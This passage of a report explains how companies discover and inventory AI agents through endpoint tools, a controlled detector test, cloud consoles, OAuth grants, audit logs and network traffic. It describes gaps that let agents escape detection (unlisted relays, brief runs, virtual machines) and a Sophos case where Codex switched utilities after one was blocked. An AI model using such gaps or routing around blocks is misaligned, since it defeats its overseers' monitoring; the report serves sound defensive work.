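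Continuous recording produces a large volume of events that somebody has to collect, store and search. The log also doesn't contain installation records or settings files, so an agent that nobody has started since logging began would not appear in it. Recording therefore works best combined with a check of those records and files. Cisco's *AI Discovery*, the documentation for one security tool, describes such a combination, with a report that an administrator can request at any time and a continuously updated view that can be filtered for agents and components that are new, changed or no longer present.

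EDR products already record most of the data a continuous rule would need. According to CrowdStrike's product announcement, as reported by the trade publication Pipeline, the company's sensor captures the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on a device. These records should therefore include the activity of a home-made agent, but the product still has to identify it as an agent.

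In September 2026, CrowdStrike announced that its Falcon Guardian product continuously discovers "known and previously unknown" agents on Windows, macOS and Linux. This claim is hard to assess because the announcement does not explain how the product recognises an agent it has no description of. "Previously unknown" could also mean unknown to the customer, in which case a list of known agent products would be enough. Another feature, which links an agent's prompts and tool calls to what then happened on the device, works only with supported agents.

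### What Microsoft Defender counts

Microsoft's endpoint security product, Defender for Endpoint, works from a list of supported agents that has grown quickly. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that discovery on Windows would start with OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and read and write files. A month later, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced a preview covering more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), published at the end of October, reports support for more than 50 agents and MCP servers. These include command-line agents such as Claude Code, desktop applications such as ChatGPT, code editors such as Cursor, and extensions for VS Code.

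Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists a single agent. Agent Detector's findings use the same unit. This grouping can hide differences within an entry. For example, Claude Code might use an MCP server connected to a production database in one of the 15 folders and no MCP servers in the others.

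Defender finds supported agents by observing their activity. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Canale and Soulis, process-based discovery identifies an agent when Defender observes its process running. This method would presumably miss an agent that was installed but never started. Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, may fill part of this gap because its separate inventory of local agents records how and where each one was installed, according to *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory for Better AI Visibility*. Microsoft also has an administration page called Shadow AI, still in public preview, for unapproved local agents on devices enrolled in Intune. An administrator may therefore see different sets of agents in different Microsoft consoles, even when each console is accurate.

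For each agent, Defender records the name, version, vendor, related process, device and user account. It can also list the MCP servers in the agent's configuration, sometimes with the address of a remote server or the command that starts a local one. Microsoft's preview documentation also lists the dates when Defender first detected the agent and last updated the entry, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. Security teams can search these records alongside Defender's process, file and network telemetry. Shteinberg suggests, for example, an alert for any newly discovered agent that has a risky configuration and runs on a privileged user's device.

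The short Python script would not appear in this inventory because it isn't a supported product. Agent Detector also depends on a list, but it lists model services instead of agents. One entry for Anthropic's API covers every script that calls it, including future scripts, whereas Defender needs an entry for each new product. A script can still avoid detection by Agent Detector if it uses a relay that isn't on the list.

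A company with Defender could find some of the agents missing from its inventory by writing its own rule. Defender's telemetry includes network connections and new processes, so it may well include the script's shell and its connection to Anthropic. The search would be much like the one Canale and Soulis propose for Sysmon. It would also need a list of model services, which the company would have to keep current.

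These methods cover only devices that report. According to the preview documentation, Microsoft's antivirus had to be running in active mode, which would exclude laptops that use another company's antivirus. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a post about endpoint security, warns that a device may be missing from the inventory or that its sensor may have stopped communicating. In either case, the device shows no agents, just like one that has none. Agent Detector addresses this by writing a summary to the Windows event log after every scan, even when it finds nothing. Canale and Soulis recommend raising an alert if a laptop sends no summary for more than a day.

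## What endpoint detection caught and missed in a controlled test

A laptop that reports on schedule may still be running agents that its detector misses. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one Windows 11 laptop, using 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. They also ran 3 deliberately difficult agents and scored them separately.

### How the test worked

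The synthetic agents were short scripts in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. Others used a local model server or controlled a browser, and one contacted its model only intermittently.

The AI components were a process that loaded a library for running models, a standalone MCP server, and a program that called a model but had no tools. Canale and Soulis left them out of the scores because none of them is an agent.

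Three of the benign workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted services unrelated to AI. Five were ordinary development tasks such as `npm install`. The last was a loop of git commands that inherited a setting for a model service but never contacted one.

Each program had eight seconds to settle, and Agent Detector then scanned three times during 24 seconds of observation. A program counted as detected if any scan flagged it with medium or high confidence. Canale and Soulis repeated the test five times with a standard user's rights and scored each program by its majority result.

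The test compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. A signature detector looked for the file names of known agents. An interpreter rule flagged any interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. An any-process rule applied the same criteria to all programs.

An AI coding agent was running the test, so Agent Detector at first linked one of the test's MCP servers to that agent, which was in fact the server's ancestor process. Canale and Soulis removed the link by starting every program through a launcher that exited immediately.

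### What each detector found

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detector | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents. The interpreter rule flagged nine agents and four benign programs, so its precision was 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69. Recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged. The rule missed three agents, so its recall was 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75.

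The signature detector could not find any of the synthetic agents, because none of them had a product's name. It did find the commercial tools installed on the same laptop.

Both behavioural rules raised false alarms on all three twins and on `npm install`. They also missed the agent with a local model and the one that drove a browser. Their precision depends heavily on the mix of programs. Without the twins, which Canale and Soulis built to defeat such rules, nine of the interpreter rule's ten alarms would have been correct, a precision of 0.90. But a developer's laptop runs far more ordinary programs than agents. With ten times as many benign programs in the same proportions, the rule would have raised 40 false alarms, and its precision would have fallen to 0.18. On the test laptop, the any-process rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

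A related problem is that the rules security companies already use to detect attacks can fire on agents doing legitimate work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a week of telemetry from customers' Windows machines in June 2026, in which coding agents triggered rules written to catch intruders. Credential-access rules accounted for 56.2% of the blocking hits, counted by machine. In one case, Codex tried to download Python's installer from the official site. When Sophos blocked the Windows utility it was using, Codex switched to another, much as an intruder might. Sophos didn't report how many agents triggered nothing, so these figures don't give an error rate.

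### Why the perfect score is flattering

Agent Detector did not score perfectly at first. An early version flagged the git loop as an agent. The next version missed all four agents whose model providers use shared content-delivery networks, because it searched the DNS cache for the wrong type of entry. Canale and Soulis initially blamed a lack of administrator rights, but a run with those rights missed the same four. They fixed both faults and reran the test, so for five of the 21 scored programs the results show only that the fixes worked.

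Majority scoring also hid some misses. Agent Detector found the intermittent agent in only three runs of five, and the same was true of an agent that used OpenAI's API. Its recall therefore depends on how one counts:

| Method of counting | Agents found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five standard-user runs | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Every standard-user run counted separately | 56 of 60 | 0.93 |
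| Majority of five administrator runs | 11 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Found in all five standard-user runs | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Majority of standard-user runs, with the three difficult agents included | 12 of 15 | 0.80 |
| Version before the DNS fix | At most 8 of 12 | At most 0.67 |

The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence intervals for Agent Detector's precision and recall both run from 0.74 to 1.00. A detector that found only 74% of such agents would still have an almost 3% chance of finding all 12. The intervals are also calculated as if the programs were a random sample, but Canale and Soulis chose them.

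Agent Detector was certain not to flag the twins, since nothing linked them to a model. A harder case, which none of the nine benign workloads covered, would be a nightly job that has a model summarise some logs and then runs a fixed backup script in a shell. The job isn't an agent, because the model doesn't choose any actions, but Agent Detector would probably report it as one.

The synthetic agents were rather like that job. Their commands were fixed in advance, and they received no response from a model. The test therefore shows that Agent Detector can find programs that contact a model and run commands, but not whether it can detect when the model is choosing those commands.

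Agent Detector also flagged all three AI components. Its finding for one of them, the program with no tools, was the same kind that counted as a detection of the intermittent agent. If the components had counted as false alarms, precision would have been 12/15, or 0.80. A company looking for any unapproved AI would want these findings, but one counting agents would have to remove them.

Agent Detector missed all three difficult agents. One reached its model through a service that Agent Detector didn't recognise, one finished before the scan began, and one ran in a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. The behavioural rules caught the first, but they would also have flagged a benign agent that behaved the same way. None of the detectors caught the other two. Catching an agent that finishes quickly requires continuous recording, and Canale and Soulis leave agents in virtual machines to controls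 on the network or in the virtualisation software.

### What an hourly scan would see

In the main test, the first scan came about nine seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was fresh. On employees' laptops, Agent Detector scans once an hour, and an agent may have started long before the scan. Canale and Soulis ran two more experiments to find out how much the timing matters.

The first used the intermittent agent, which called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed each connection after five seconds. In the main test, its calls and the scans both ran on regular schedules, so whether they coincided depended on differences of less than a second. This time, Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent was connected during 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%). Only four scans also caught one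 of its brief shells and so identified it as a probable agent.

The 15 detections depended on Anthropic's reserved address range. If the provider used shared addresses, Agent Detector would also need to observe a shell, and the rate would be closer to four in 40.

If an agent worked like this for an eight-hour day, hourly scans would check it eight times. If the scans were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 98% at the higher rate and 57% at the lower one. If it worked for only an hour, the chances would be about 38% and 10%.

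The second experiment tested detection of agents that keep one connection open to a provider on shared addresses. Agent Detector can identify these agents only while the provider's name is in the DNS cache. In each of three runs, Canale and Soulis ran one such agent for each of four providers and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes.

| Provider | How long Agent Detector could identify the connection |
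|---|---|
| Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq | About two to five minutes |
| OpenAI | 55 seconds, 10 seconds and not at all in the three repetitions |

All 12 connections stayed open to the end, but Agent Detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. If a connection can be identified for five minutes, an hourly scan at a random moment has a one in 12 chance of falling within that time. For OpenAI the chance is below one in 60. Later scans won't identify the connection, even if it stays open all day, unless a program on the laptop looks up the same name again. Agents that frequently reconnect repeat the lookup themselves. When Canale and Soulis had the agents close each connection after use, Agent Detector identified 25 of the 31 connections it found open.

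Because of these differences, a company that counts its employees' home-made agents by provider would tend to overstate Anthropic's share. A home-made script that calls Anthropic is identifiable whenever it is connected, while the same script calling OpenAI may be identifiable for less than a minute.

Timing matters much less for installed commercial agents. A scan run after someone has closed Claude Code would still list it, but as recently used or installed instead of active.

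### The cost of looking more often

A scan with a standard user's rights took a median of 154 milliseconds and used 406 milliseconds of processor time, spread across several cores. With administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run Agent Detector, a scan took 168 milliseconds and used 469 milliseconds of processor time. Hourly scans would use about 11 seconds of processor time a day.

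A company could reasonably scan every minute, since that would take about 11 minutes of processor time a day, or less than 1% of one core. Scans this frequent would usually fall within the identification period for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, but they would catch a five-second script only about one time in 12. The company would also have to change how Agent Detector notifies employees. Whenever a scan finds an unapproved tool, it currently shows a notice that the user must acknowledge, and few people would tolerate that every minute.

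Continuous recording adds more overhead, though the available measurements come from a different system. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux monitor that follows agents' processes and file accesses from inside the kernel. It slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues were tracing what agents did, so their figures show roughly how much continuous monitoring slows a system, but not how many unknown agents it would find.

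### Commercial tools have no comparable test

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of how well commercial products discover AI agents. The nearest equivalent is AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), in which nine products earned certification for exposing a simulated 14-stage attack. The test also checked whether products raised too many alerts during harmless administrative work, as a test of agent discovery would need to. AV-Comparatives names only the products that passed.

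Other independent tests cover different risks. MITRE, a US research organisation, imitates known attackers, such as the espionage group Mustang Panda, to see which products detect them. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios for products that filter the inputs and outputs of AI systems. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization adopted its first guidelines for testing agent security only on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page, and no discovery test seems to have followed them yet.

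The sellers' own material doesn't supply the missing evidence. Microsoft lists the agents that Defender supports but doesn't publish how often Defender misses one or raises a false alarm. Milovanovic's *10 Best Shadow AI Detection Tools for 2026* compares products by their documented features, but it appears on the website of Knostic, which sells one of the products, and it recommends Knostic's.

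Canale and Soulis have published their test programs, so a security team could run them alongside real agents such as Claude Code on a few laptops that already have a commercial discovery tool, and see which ones the tool reports. The team should start the agents at random times of day and let some run for hours, because scanning seconds after launch would make almost any detector look better than it is.

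## How agents are found from cloud consoles, access grants and network logs

Detectors on every company laptop would still miss an agent that runs in a data centre. A company can look for such agents in the lists that hosting platforms keep, records of the access employees have given to outside tools, cloud audit logs and network traffic. These sources can reveal an agent only if it uses a system that the company administers.

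### Agents built in a platform the company runs

When an employee builds an agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio, the platform stores its definition, so an administrator can request a list of agents. According to Microsoft, the Copilot Studio inventory covers unpublished drafts as well as published agents, and changes usually appear within 20 minutes. Each entry lists the agent's creator, its owner and the date it was last published. Fields still in preview list the agent's model and its connectors, which link it to other applications. These fields also show whether each connector uses the credentials of the agent's builder or of the person talking to it, which affects what the agent can reach.

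The inventory has some gaps. Bots built with the first version of the product appear only on a separate page. If a builder adds a connector to a published agent, the inventory doesn't show it until the builder publishes the new version. If an agent has more than 200 connectors, the inventory shows only 200 of them, chosen at random.

The list also includes programs that aren't agents by the three-property definition. A Copilot Studio agent with "classic" orchestration follows dialogue trees that a person wrote, while a model chooses the next action in one with "generative" orchestration. Administrators can separate the two using another preview field.

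Microsoft's consoles give different totals for agents, as *Power Platform inventory* explains. Suppose employees have built 40 agents in Copilot Studio and published 25 of them, and the company also offers its staff 100 agents from Microsoft and other vendors. The Power Platform inventory would show only the 40 agents that employees built, including the 15 drafts. The Microsoft 365 admin center would show 125 agents, because it leaves out the drafts and adds the 100 from vendors.

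Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for running models and building agents, is harder to search. Its ListAgents request returns the agents in one account, but a large company may have hundreds of accounts. ListAgents presumably also omits agents that have no stored definition. AWS's *Configure an inline agent at runtime* describes such agents, whose model, instructions and tools the developer supplies in the request that starts them.

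AWS has partly automated the search for agents across accounts. When AWS (2026) released a preview of its Agent Registry in April, teams had to create the records themselves. AWS (2026) announced the full release on 31 August. Once a company's management account authorises it, the Registry now detects each AgentCore Runtime, a hosted environment for running agents, and each AgentCore Gateway, through which agents reach their tools, and creates records for them automatically. AWS says the first search can take up to 20 minutes.

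Automatic detection covers only those two types of resource, so it doesn't find an agent that an engineer runs on an ordinary rented server. It also works in one Region (a geographical division of AWS's cloud) at a time, and at release the Registry was available in only five. It can overcount agents because it can't distinguish an agent from a standalone MCP server in a Runtime, and it labels both as agents until somebody corrects the record. Each record's name combines the account number, Region and resource identifier, so someone still has to find out what the agent does and who is responsible for it.

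Microsoft's registry sync imports agents from other companies' platforms, including Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Salesforce Agentforce. Microsoft describes it as a preview in which an administrator starts each import by hand, so the list can miss changes made since the last import. For Agentforce, the administrator first sets up an application in Salesforce and gives Microsoft its key and secret. For Bedrock, the administrator supplies an access key for an account that can list agents. Microsoft also asks for permission to run and delete them, so someone who stole the key could do both.

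The permissions Microsoft requests suggest that its import covers the agents that ListAgents returns, while AWS's automatic detection covers AgentCore. A company that uses both kinds of agent could get two lists of its AWS agents with no entries in common.

These lists also include only current agents. Microsoft removes a Copilot Studio agent's registry entry when someone deletes the agent, though it keeps the past telemetry. AWS likewise removes an automatically detected record when the resource disappears. An investigator would have to search the logs to find an agent that existed for one afternoon last month.

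Agents hosted by outside providers appear in a company's console only if the provider has connected them. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that agents from several partners, including Zendesk and Egnyte, would be ready to appear in its Agent 365 console. To find agents from other providers, a company usually has to look for the access its employees have granted them.

### Tools that employees connect through OAuth

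When an employee connects an outside AI tool to company data through OAuth, the system that holds the data can record the grant, wherever the tool runs. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, the record in Google Workspace contains the application's name and identifier, the user who consented, the scopes, the Google product and usually an IP address. One entry might show that an employee gave a meeting assistant access to her calendar and all her Drive files, but it wouldn't show which files the assistant opened.

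Microsoft Entra keeps similar records. It logs a user's approval as "Consent to application" and uses a different event when an administrator gives permissions to the application itself. Searching only for user consent would miss unattended agents that have their own permissions, and these agents may have broader access than any one employee.

To pick out the agents, the company needs to know which applications are AI tools. Okta's product tags AI-related grants, but developers choose their applications' names, and one called "Calendar Helper" could be an agent or a simple script. When Push Security tried to find out who had published an application in Google's records, it found the display name, the scopes and an identifier, but nothing that identified the publisher. An established application can also gain an agent in an update, and no new grant would appear if its existing scopes were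 sufficient.

Alerts based on scopes depend less on a catalogue. Google's *Monitor & restrict data access* describes how administrators can be alerted whenever a user grants particular scopes. An alert for full access to Drive would catch an unknown AI tool, but also every ordinary application that requests the same access.

A grant proves that an application has access, but not that an agent is running. An employee may have tried a tool for ten minutes in January and forgotten it, while the grant remains valid in December. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* separates permission from use:

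| Event in Google's log | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | A user gave an application access | Whether the application ever used it |
| Activity | Someone used the application's token to call a Google service, which returned a given number of bytes | Whether an agent, an ordinary program or a thief made the call |
| Deny | Google refused an application's request for access | Whether the user found another way to share the data |
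| Revoke | The access ended | What the application had already copied |

Only some editions of Google's products, such as Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, include activity events. With other editions, a company can find the grant but can't use this log to check whether the application is still collecting data.

Even recent activity may not come from the agent. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2025 campaign in which intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Because the intruders used Drift's access, a customer who saw the requests could easily have taken them for Drift's normal work.

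In 2026, attackers similarly used Google Workspace tokens from the AI company Context.ai to enter the internal systems of Vercel, a cloud hosting company. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware at Context.ai. A stolen token can work even if its owner no longer uses the tool, so the search should also include idle grants.

Searching the audit log can miss access grants, because a grant can outlast its log entry. Microsoft's log keeps entries for 180 or 365 days, depending on the licence, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Checking Audit Logs for Consent Permission Grants* (2022). It is therefore better to list current grants first and then use the log to find out who approved them and when. Google lets administrators request a list of all of a given user's tokens.

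OAuth grants don't reveal agents that use a copied API key or a user's password, because those agents never request a token. Grants also don't reveal tools that employees paste company data into.

### Model calls in cloud audit logs

An agent that an engineer runs on a rented server may be missing from every platform list and have no OAuth grant. But if it calls a model through the company's cloud account, the cloud provider may log the call. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives a sample entry from the AWS audit log. The entry includes a user name, an access key identifier, an IP address, the model, and details of the calling software (a Python library on a Mac), but it doesn't name an agent. The model in the sample is Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so a search for every model call would also return programs that aren't agents.

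The same log can help narrow the search. If a service account calls a language model 300 times between two and three in the morning and changes the settings of other cloud services between calls, that would be a good reason to find out what is using the account. But a fixed script that uses a model, or several programs sharing the account, could leave much the same entries.

How much of this a company can see depends heavily on its logging settings:

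| Event in AWS | Does AWS log it by default? |
|---|---|
| Someone creates a Bedrock agent | Yes |
| A program calls a language model through the `bedrock-runtime` address | Yes, for most types of call |
| A program calls a model through the newer `bedrock-mantle` address | No |
| A program starts a Bedrock agent, including one defined in the request | No |
| An agent calls a tool through an AgentCore Gateway | No |

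Customers can turn on the missing log entries for an extra charge. Until they do, when a developer defines a Bedrock agent in the request that starts it, the logs contain no creation event and no record of that request.

AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that events from the newer address carry a different source name, so searches written for the older address won't find them. A company could turn on the extra logging, keep its old search and wrongly conclude that an agent had stopped when its developer had only switched it to the newer address.

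When a model streams its answer through the older address, AWS records one event for the request and another when the answer is complete. Counting both events doubles the reported number of streamed calls.

Logs of prompts and answers would often show whether a program is an agent, since they can contain the list of tools and the model's requests to use them. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that customers must turn on this logging separately for each account and Region, and that it covers only the older address.

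None of these settings helps find an agent that runs on an AWS server but calls OpenAI directly. Its model calls don't pass through Bedrock, so Bedrock doesn't log them. OpenAI would link the usage to the account that owns the API key, which may be the engineer's personal account.

### Registering agents from their traces

Developers often record what their AI programs do in order to find faults. Services such as LangSmith collect traces, which show the steps a program took to answer a request, including its model calls. Traces usually contain more information about a program than an audit log does, and they can show which project it belongs to.

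*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes using traces to fill in the inventory automatically. A scheduled job collects recent trace metadata from LangSmith or Datadog, another monitoring service. For each trace, it looks up the source system's identifier in the company's registry. If there is no match, the job creates an entry, marks it as pending review and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level.

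The idea is sensible, but the published test provides little evidence for it. Bandara and colleagues ran their system once, on 6 April 2026, in a single workspace belonging to a company they call Acme Financial Services. It examined 2,847 traces from four projects and found unprotected personal data in them. The only undeclared system it reported was a custom classifier, which a separate check found by comparing the models active in Bedrock with the registry. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, so it isn't an agent unless someone also gives it a loop and tools. The test supports comparing a cloud platform's list with the registry, but leaves registration from traces largely untested.

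Bandara and colleagues also greatly overstate what discovery from telemetry can do when they argue that it leaves no AI system unknown. A trace exists only if a developer has set up tracing, and the discovery job can read it only if the company has connected the monitoring account that holds it. An employee's short script probably meets neither condition.

Automatic registration can also make an inventory look better than it is. If the job registers 50 new agents overnight, the company has 50 fewer unregistered agents, although nobody has reviewed any of them. A company using this method should count entries pending review separately. Some entries may also be duplicates, since changing a project's identifier would presumably create a second entry.

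### What network traffic reveals

A company can also look for agents in its devices' internet traffic. The simplest method is to compare the destinations with a list of model providers. As on the laptop, the list has to be current, and this method will miss a relay with an unfamiliar name. It can also miss agents inside business applications. If an employee opens an Agentforce agent in Salesforce, her browser connects to Salesforce, as it would for any other work there, and Salesforce's servers contact the model.

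Encryption hides most of the remaining detail. Without decrypting the traffic, the company may learn that a laptop contacted Anthropic, but not whether the request included tools. Many companies therefore use TLS inspection, in which a service between the device and the website decrypts, examines and re-encrypts the traffic. This shows much more, but it also exposes employees' private messages and passwords to the inspection service.

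Microsoft Entra has a preview feature that uses TLS inspection to find agents. A program on the laptop, the Global Secure Access client, sends internet traffic through Microsoft's service, which looks for agent activity. The service reports each agent's user, device, process, destinations and traffic volume. Microsoft doesn't explain how the service recognises agents, so it is hard to predict which ones would be missed. One of Microsoft's examples of a shadow agent is Ollama, which runs models but isn't an agent by the three-property definition.

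The service labels an agent "managed" if it is registered in Entra Agent ID and "shadow" if it isn't. Neither label shows whether the company has approved the agent. If a company has approved Claude Code but hasn't registered the installations in Entra, they would count as shadow agents. An agent that an employee built in Copilot Studio without telling anyone would presumably count as managed, because Entra gives it an identity automatically. The labels are useful for finding agents that lack an Entra identity, but the company still has to compare the labels with its own record of approvals.

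In preview, Microsoft's feature finds agents on devices with the client and TLS inspection, and agents in Copilot Studio if the customer has connected that product to the service. This is much less than Microsoft's description of the feature, which says it reveals every agent that reaches the internet from a customer's environment. The preview does not cover agents on rented servers or employees' personal phones. Company laptops can remain covered at home because the client is installed on them, whereas equipment in the office records a laptop's traffic only while the laptop is there or connected to the office network remotely.

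Agents with local models are also difficult to find this way, because their prompts and answers never leave the laptop. The company may notice the model being downloaded, or a later connection when the agent pushes code to GitHub, but a developer working by hand could do both, so evidence on the device is far more useful.

*Governing at Machine Speed*, a 2026 paper by Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, proposes relying less on lists of destinations and classifying traffic by the pattern of interactions, the use of tokens (the units of text that models process) and the delay before each response. Their system would combine this with OAuth grants, browser extensions and other sources, and register any unknown AI system it found. They present it as a theoretical design and have not tested it in a company. It would also face the problem of behavioural twins, since an ordinary program that calls a model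 at regular intervals could produce traffic very similar to an agent's.

### An agent on a personal account

Suppose a sales manager uses a project-planning application that includes an agent. She uses a personal account and opens the application only on her home computer, which her employer doesn't manage. On Monday, she uploads a list of customers and asks the agent to write to them. On Wednesday, she connects the application to her work Google Drive so that the agent can fetch newer lists itself. She approves the connection by signing in to Google with her work account.

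| Source | Monday | Wednesday | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio and AWS lists | Nothing | Nothing | The agent runs at an outside provider |
| EDR software | Nothing | Nothing | It isn't installed on her home computer |
| Okta's browser plug-in | Nothing | Nothing | It works only in managed browsers |
| Google's OAuth log | Nothing | The application, her work account and the scopes | She granted access to company data |
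| AWS audit log | Nothing | Nothing | The agent doesn't use the company's AWS account |
| Company network | Nothing | Nothing | Her traffic goes through her home connection, and the provider contacts Google directly |

The OAuth entry on Wednesday is the company's only direct lead, but nothing in it refers to an agent, so someone would have to recognise the application and know that it includes one. If the company's edition of Google Workspace records activity, regular file requests at three in the morning would suggest that software was making them, but that software could be an ordinary synchronisation feature. The provider could confirm whether an agent made the requests, but its customer is the sales manager, and it may have no agreement with her employer.

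If an administrator had already blocked the application, Google's log would show a denied request instead. The company would learn that she had tried to connect it, and the agent would have no access to her Drive. She could still upload files by hand, as she did on Monday. The system she downloaded the customer list from may have logged the download, but the entry would look the same if she had only wanted to print the list.

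## How separate findings become one inventory

Searches of laptops, cloud consoles, access grants and network logs each produce a separate list, and one agent can appear on several lists under different names. Before a company can count or review its agents, someone has to work out which findings describe the same agent.

### One agent, three findings

Suppose an engineer writes an agent in Python that reads customers' complaints and drafts replies. Its loop runs on her work laptop. It fetches the complaints from Google Drive through an OAuth grant and calls a model in Amazon Bedrock through a service account. A thorough search would find all three:

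| Finding | Name in the source | Other useful fields |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop process | `python.exe` | User, device, script location, start time, remote service |
| OAuth grant | Complaint Helper | User who consented, application identifier, scopes, IP address |
| Cloud service account | `svc-drafts` | Access key identifier, IP address, model, time of each call |

The names have nothing in common, so the match has to rely on other fields. The best evidence is a specific identifier that appears in two places. If the script's settings file contains the application identifier from Google's log and the access key identifier from the AWS log, the script can almost certainly use both. But other programs may use the same key, so the script may not have made every call in the AWS log.

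Matching times and IP addresses are weaker evidence. The AWS log might record a call from the laptop's IP address in the same second that the script connected to Bedrock. But a whole office can share one public IP address, and another program could have made the call at that moment. Twenty such matches in a week would be much stronger evidence than one.

The user's name is an even weaker basis for matching, though identity systems often use it. Elastic's *Entity resolution*, the documentation for a security-analytics product, describes automatically linking an Okta account to an Active Directory account with the same email address. This works for people because an email address normally belongs to one person, but one person may run several agents. If the engineer also uses Claude Code and a meeting assistant, matching on her email address would merge three agents into one. It would also miss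 the service account, which doesn't belong to any individual.

Only the laptop process is an agent. The grant and the service account give it access to other systems, and several agents could share the account. The inventory should therefore have one entry for the agent, linked to separate entries for the grant and the account.

Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication* explains that missed matches split up information about one thing, while false merges combine information about different things. If the company misses the matches here, it may count three agents instead of one. When the engineer deletes her script, someone may then mark the laptop entry as retired but leave the grant and the access key working.

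A false merge could combine the complaint agent with Claude Code, which the company has approved. The complaint agent would then appear to be approved when it wasn't, and it would no longer be counted as a separate agent. The engineer's daily use of Claude Code would also make the complaint agent look active long after she had abandoned it.

False merges are usually worse than duplicates, because duplicates stay on the list, where someone may notice them. It makes sense to merge automatically only on specific identifiers and to have a person confirm weaker matches. Merges should also be easy to undo. Elastic keeps the original records and links them to a primary record, and its automatic matching doesn't override a person's decision.

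Listing all the findings in one place is easier than matching them. Microsoft Defender shows cloud agents and local agents in separate tabs. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since added local agents to the registry in its Agent 365 console. A combined list is convenient, but it doesn't by itself connect the engineer's script to its service account.

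### What an entry should contain

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, asked practitioners what they needed to govern large numbers of agents. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They interviewed 10 practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

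The interviewees also wanted agent cards, which would describe each agent in a standard format. A card would include the agent's risk assessment, tools, expected behaviour and level of autonomy, along with evidence that the agent has only the access it needs.

The support for inventories and cards comes from the interviews. The survey results Elsayed and Jones report are about other controls. For example, 80.2% of respondents rated automatic safeguards that block agents when they violate a policy as critical or highly critical. The study is therefore decent evidence of what a small group of practitioners want, but it doesn't test whether inventories reduce harm.

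An entry for the complaint agent might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number assigned by the company, plus the identifier from each source |
| Owner | The engineer, with her team as backup |
| Purpose | Drafts replies to complaints; a person sends them |
| Location | The engineer's work laptop |
| Model | The model's name and version, called through Bedrock |
| Tools | Drive file reader, command shell |
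| Credentials | References to the OAuth grant and access key, without the secrets themselves |
| Effective access | All the engineer's Drive files, her laptop files and whatever the service account can reach |
| Last activity | 3 December 2026, from the AWS log |
| Evidence | The three findings, their dates and the fields that matched |
| Approval status | Pending review |

Discovery can supply much of this, but usually not the purpose or the approval, and only the proposed owner can confirm that she accepts responsibility. An entry should also distinguish "no tools" from "tools unknown", because a reviewer could easily take an empty field to mean that the agent can't do much. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* explains that its registry reads the skills of agents that support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. The registry can register other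 agents on supported services, but it can't automatically capture their address, identity or skills.

Microsoft's table of agent records, AgentsInfo, has columns for owners, model, tools, MCP servers and permissions. It also has five different identifiers, including one from the platform where the agent originated, which should make it much easier to match records of the same agent. But the table has no column for the agent's last activity. The status "Active" describes the agent's current state in the organisation and doesn't mean that anyone has used it recently. To check that, an analyst would need to look up the agent's usage data using one of the identifiers.

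The same table stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so counting its rows would count many agents several times. Microsoft's sample query keeps only the latest snapshot for each identifier and then removes deleted agents.

### When agents change

Some agents last only minutes, and giving each one its own entry would make the others hard to find. It is better to have one entry for the definition they are created from and keep individual runs in the activity logs. Microsoft's table similarly records how many agents came from the same identity template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint.

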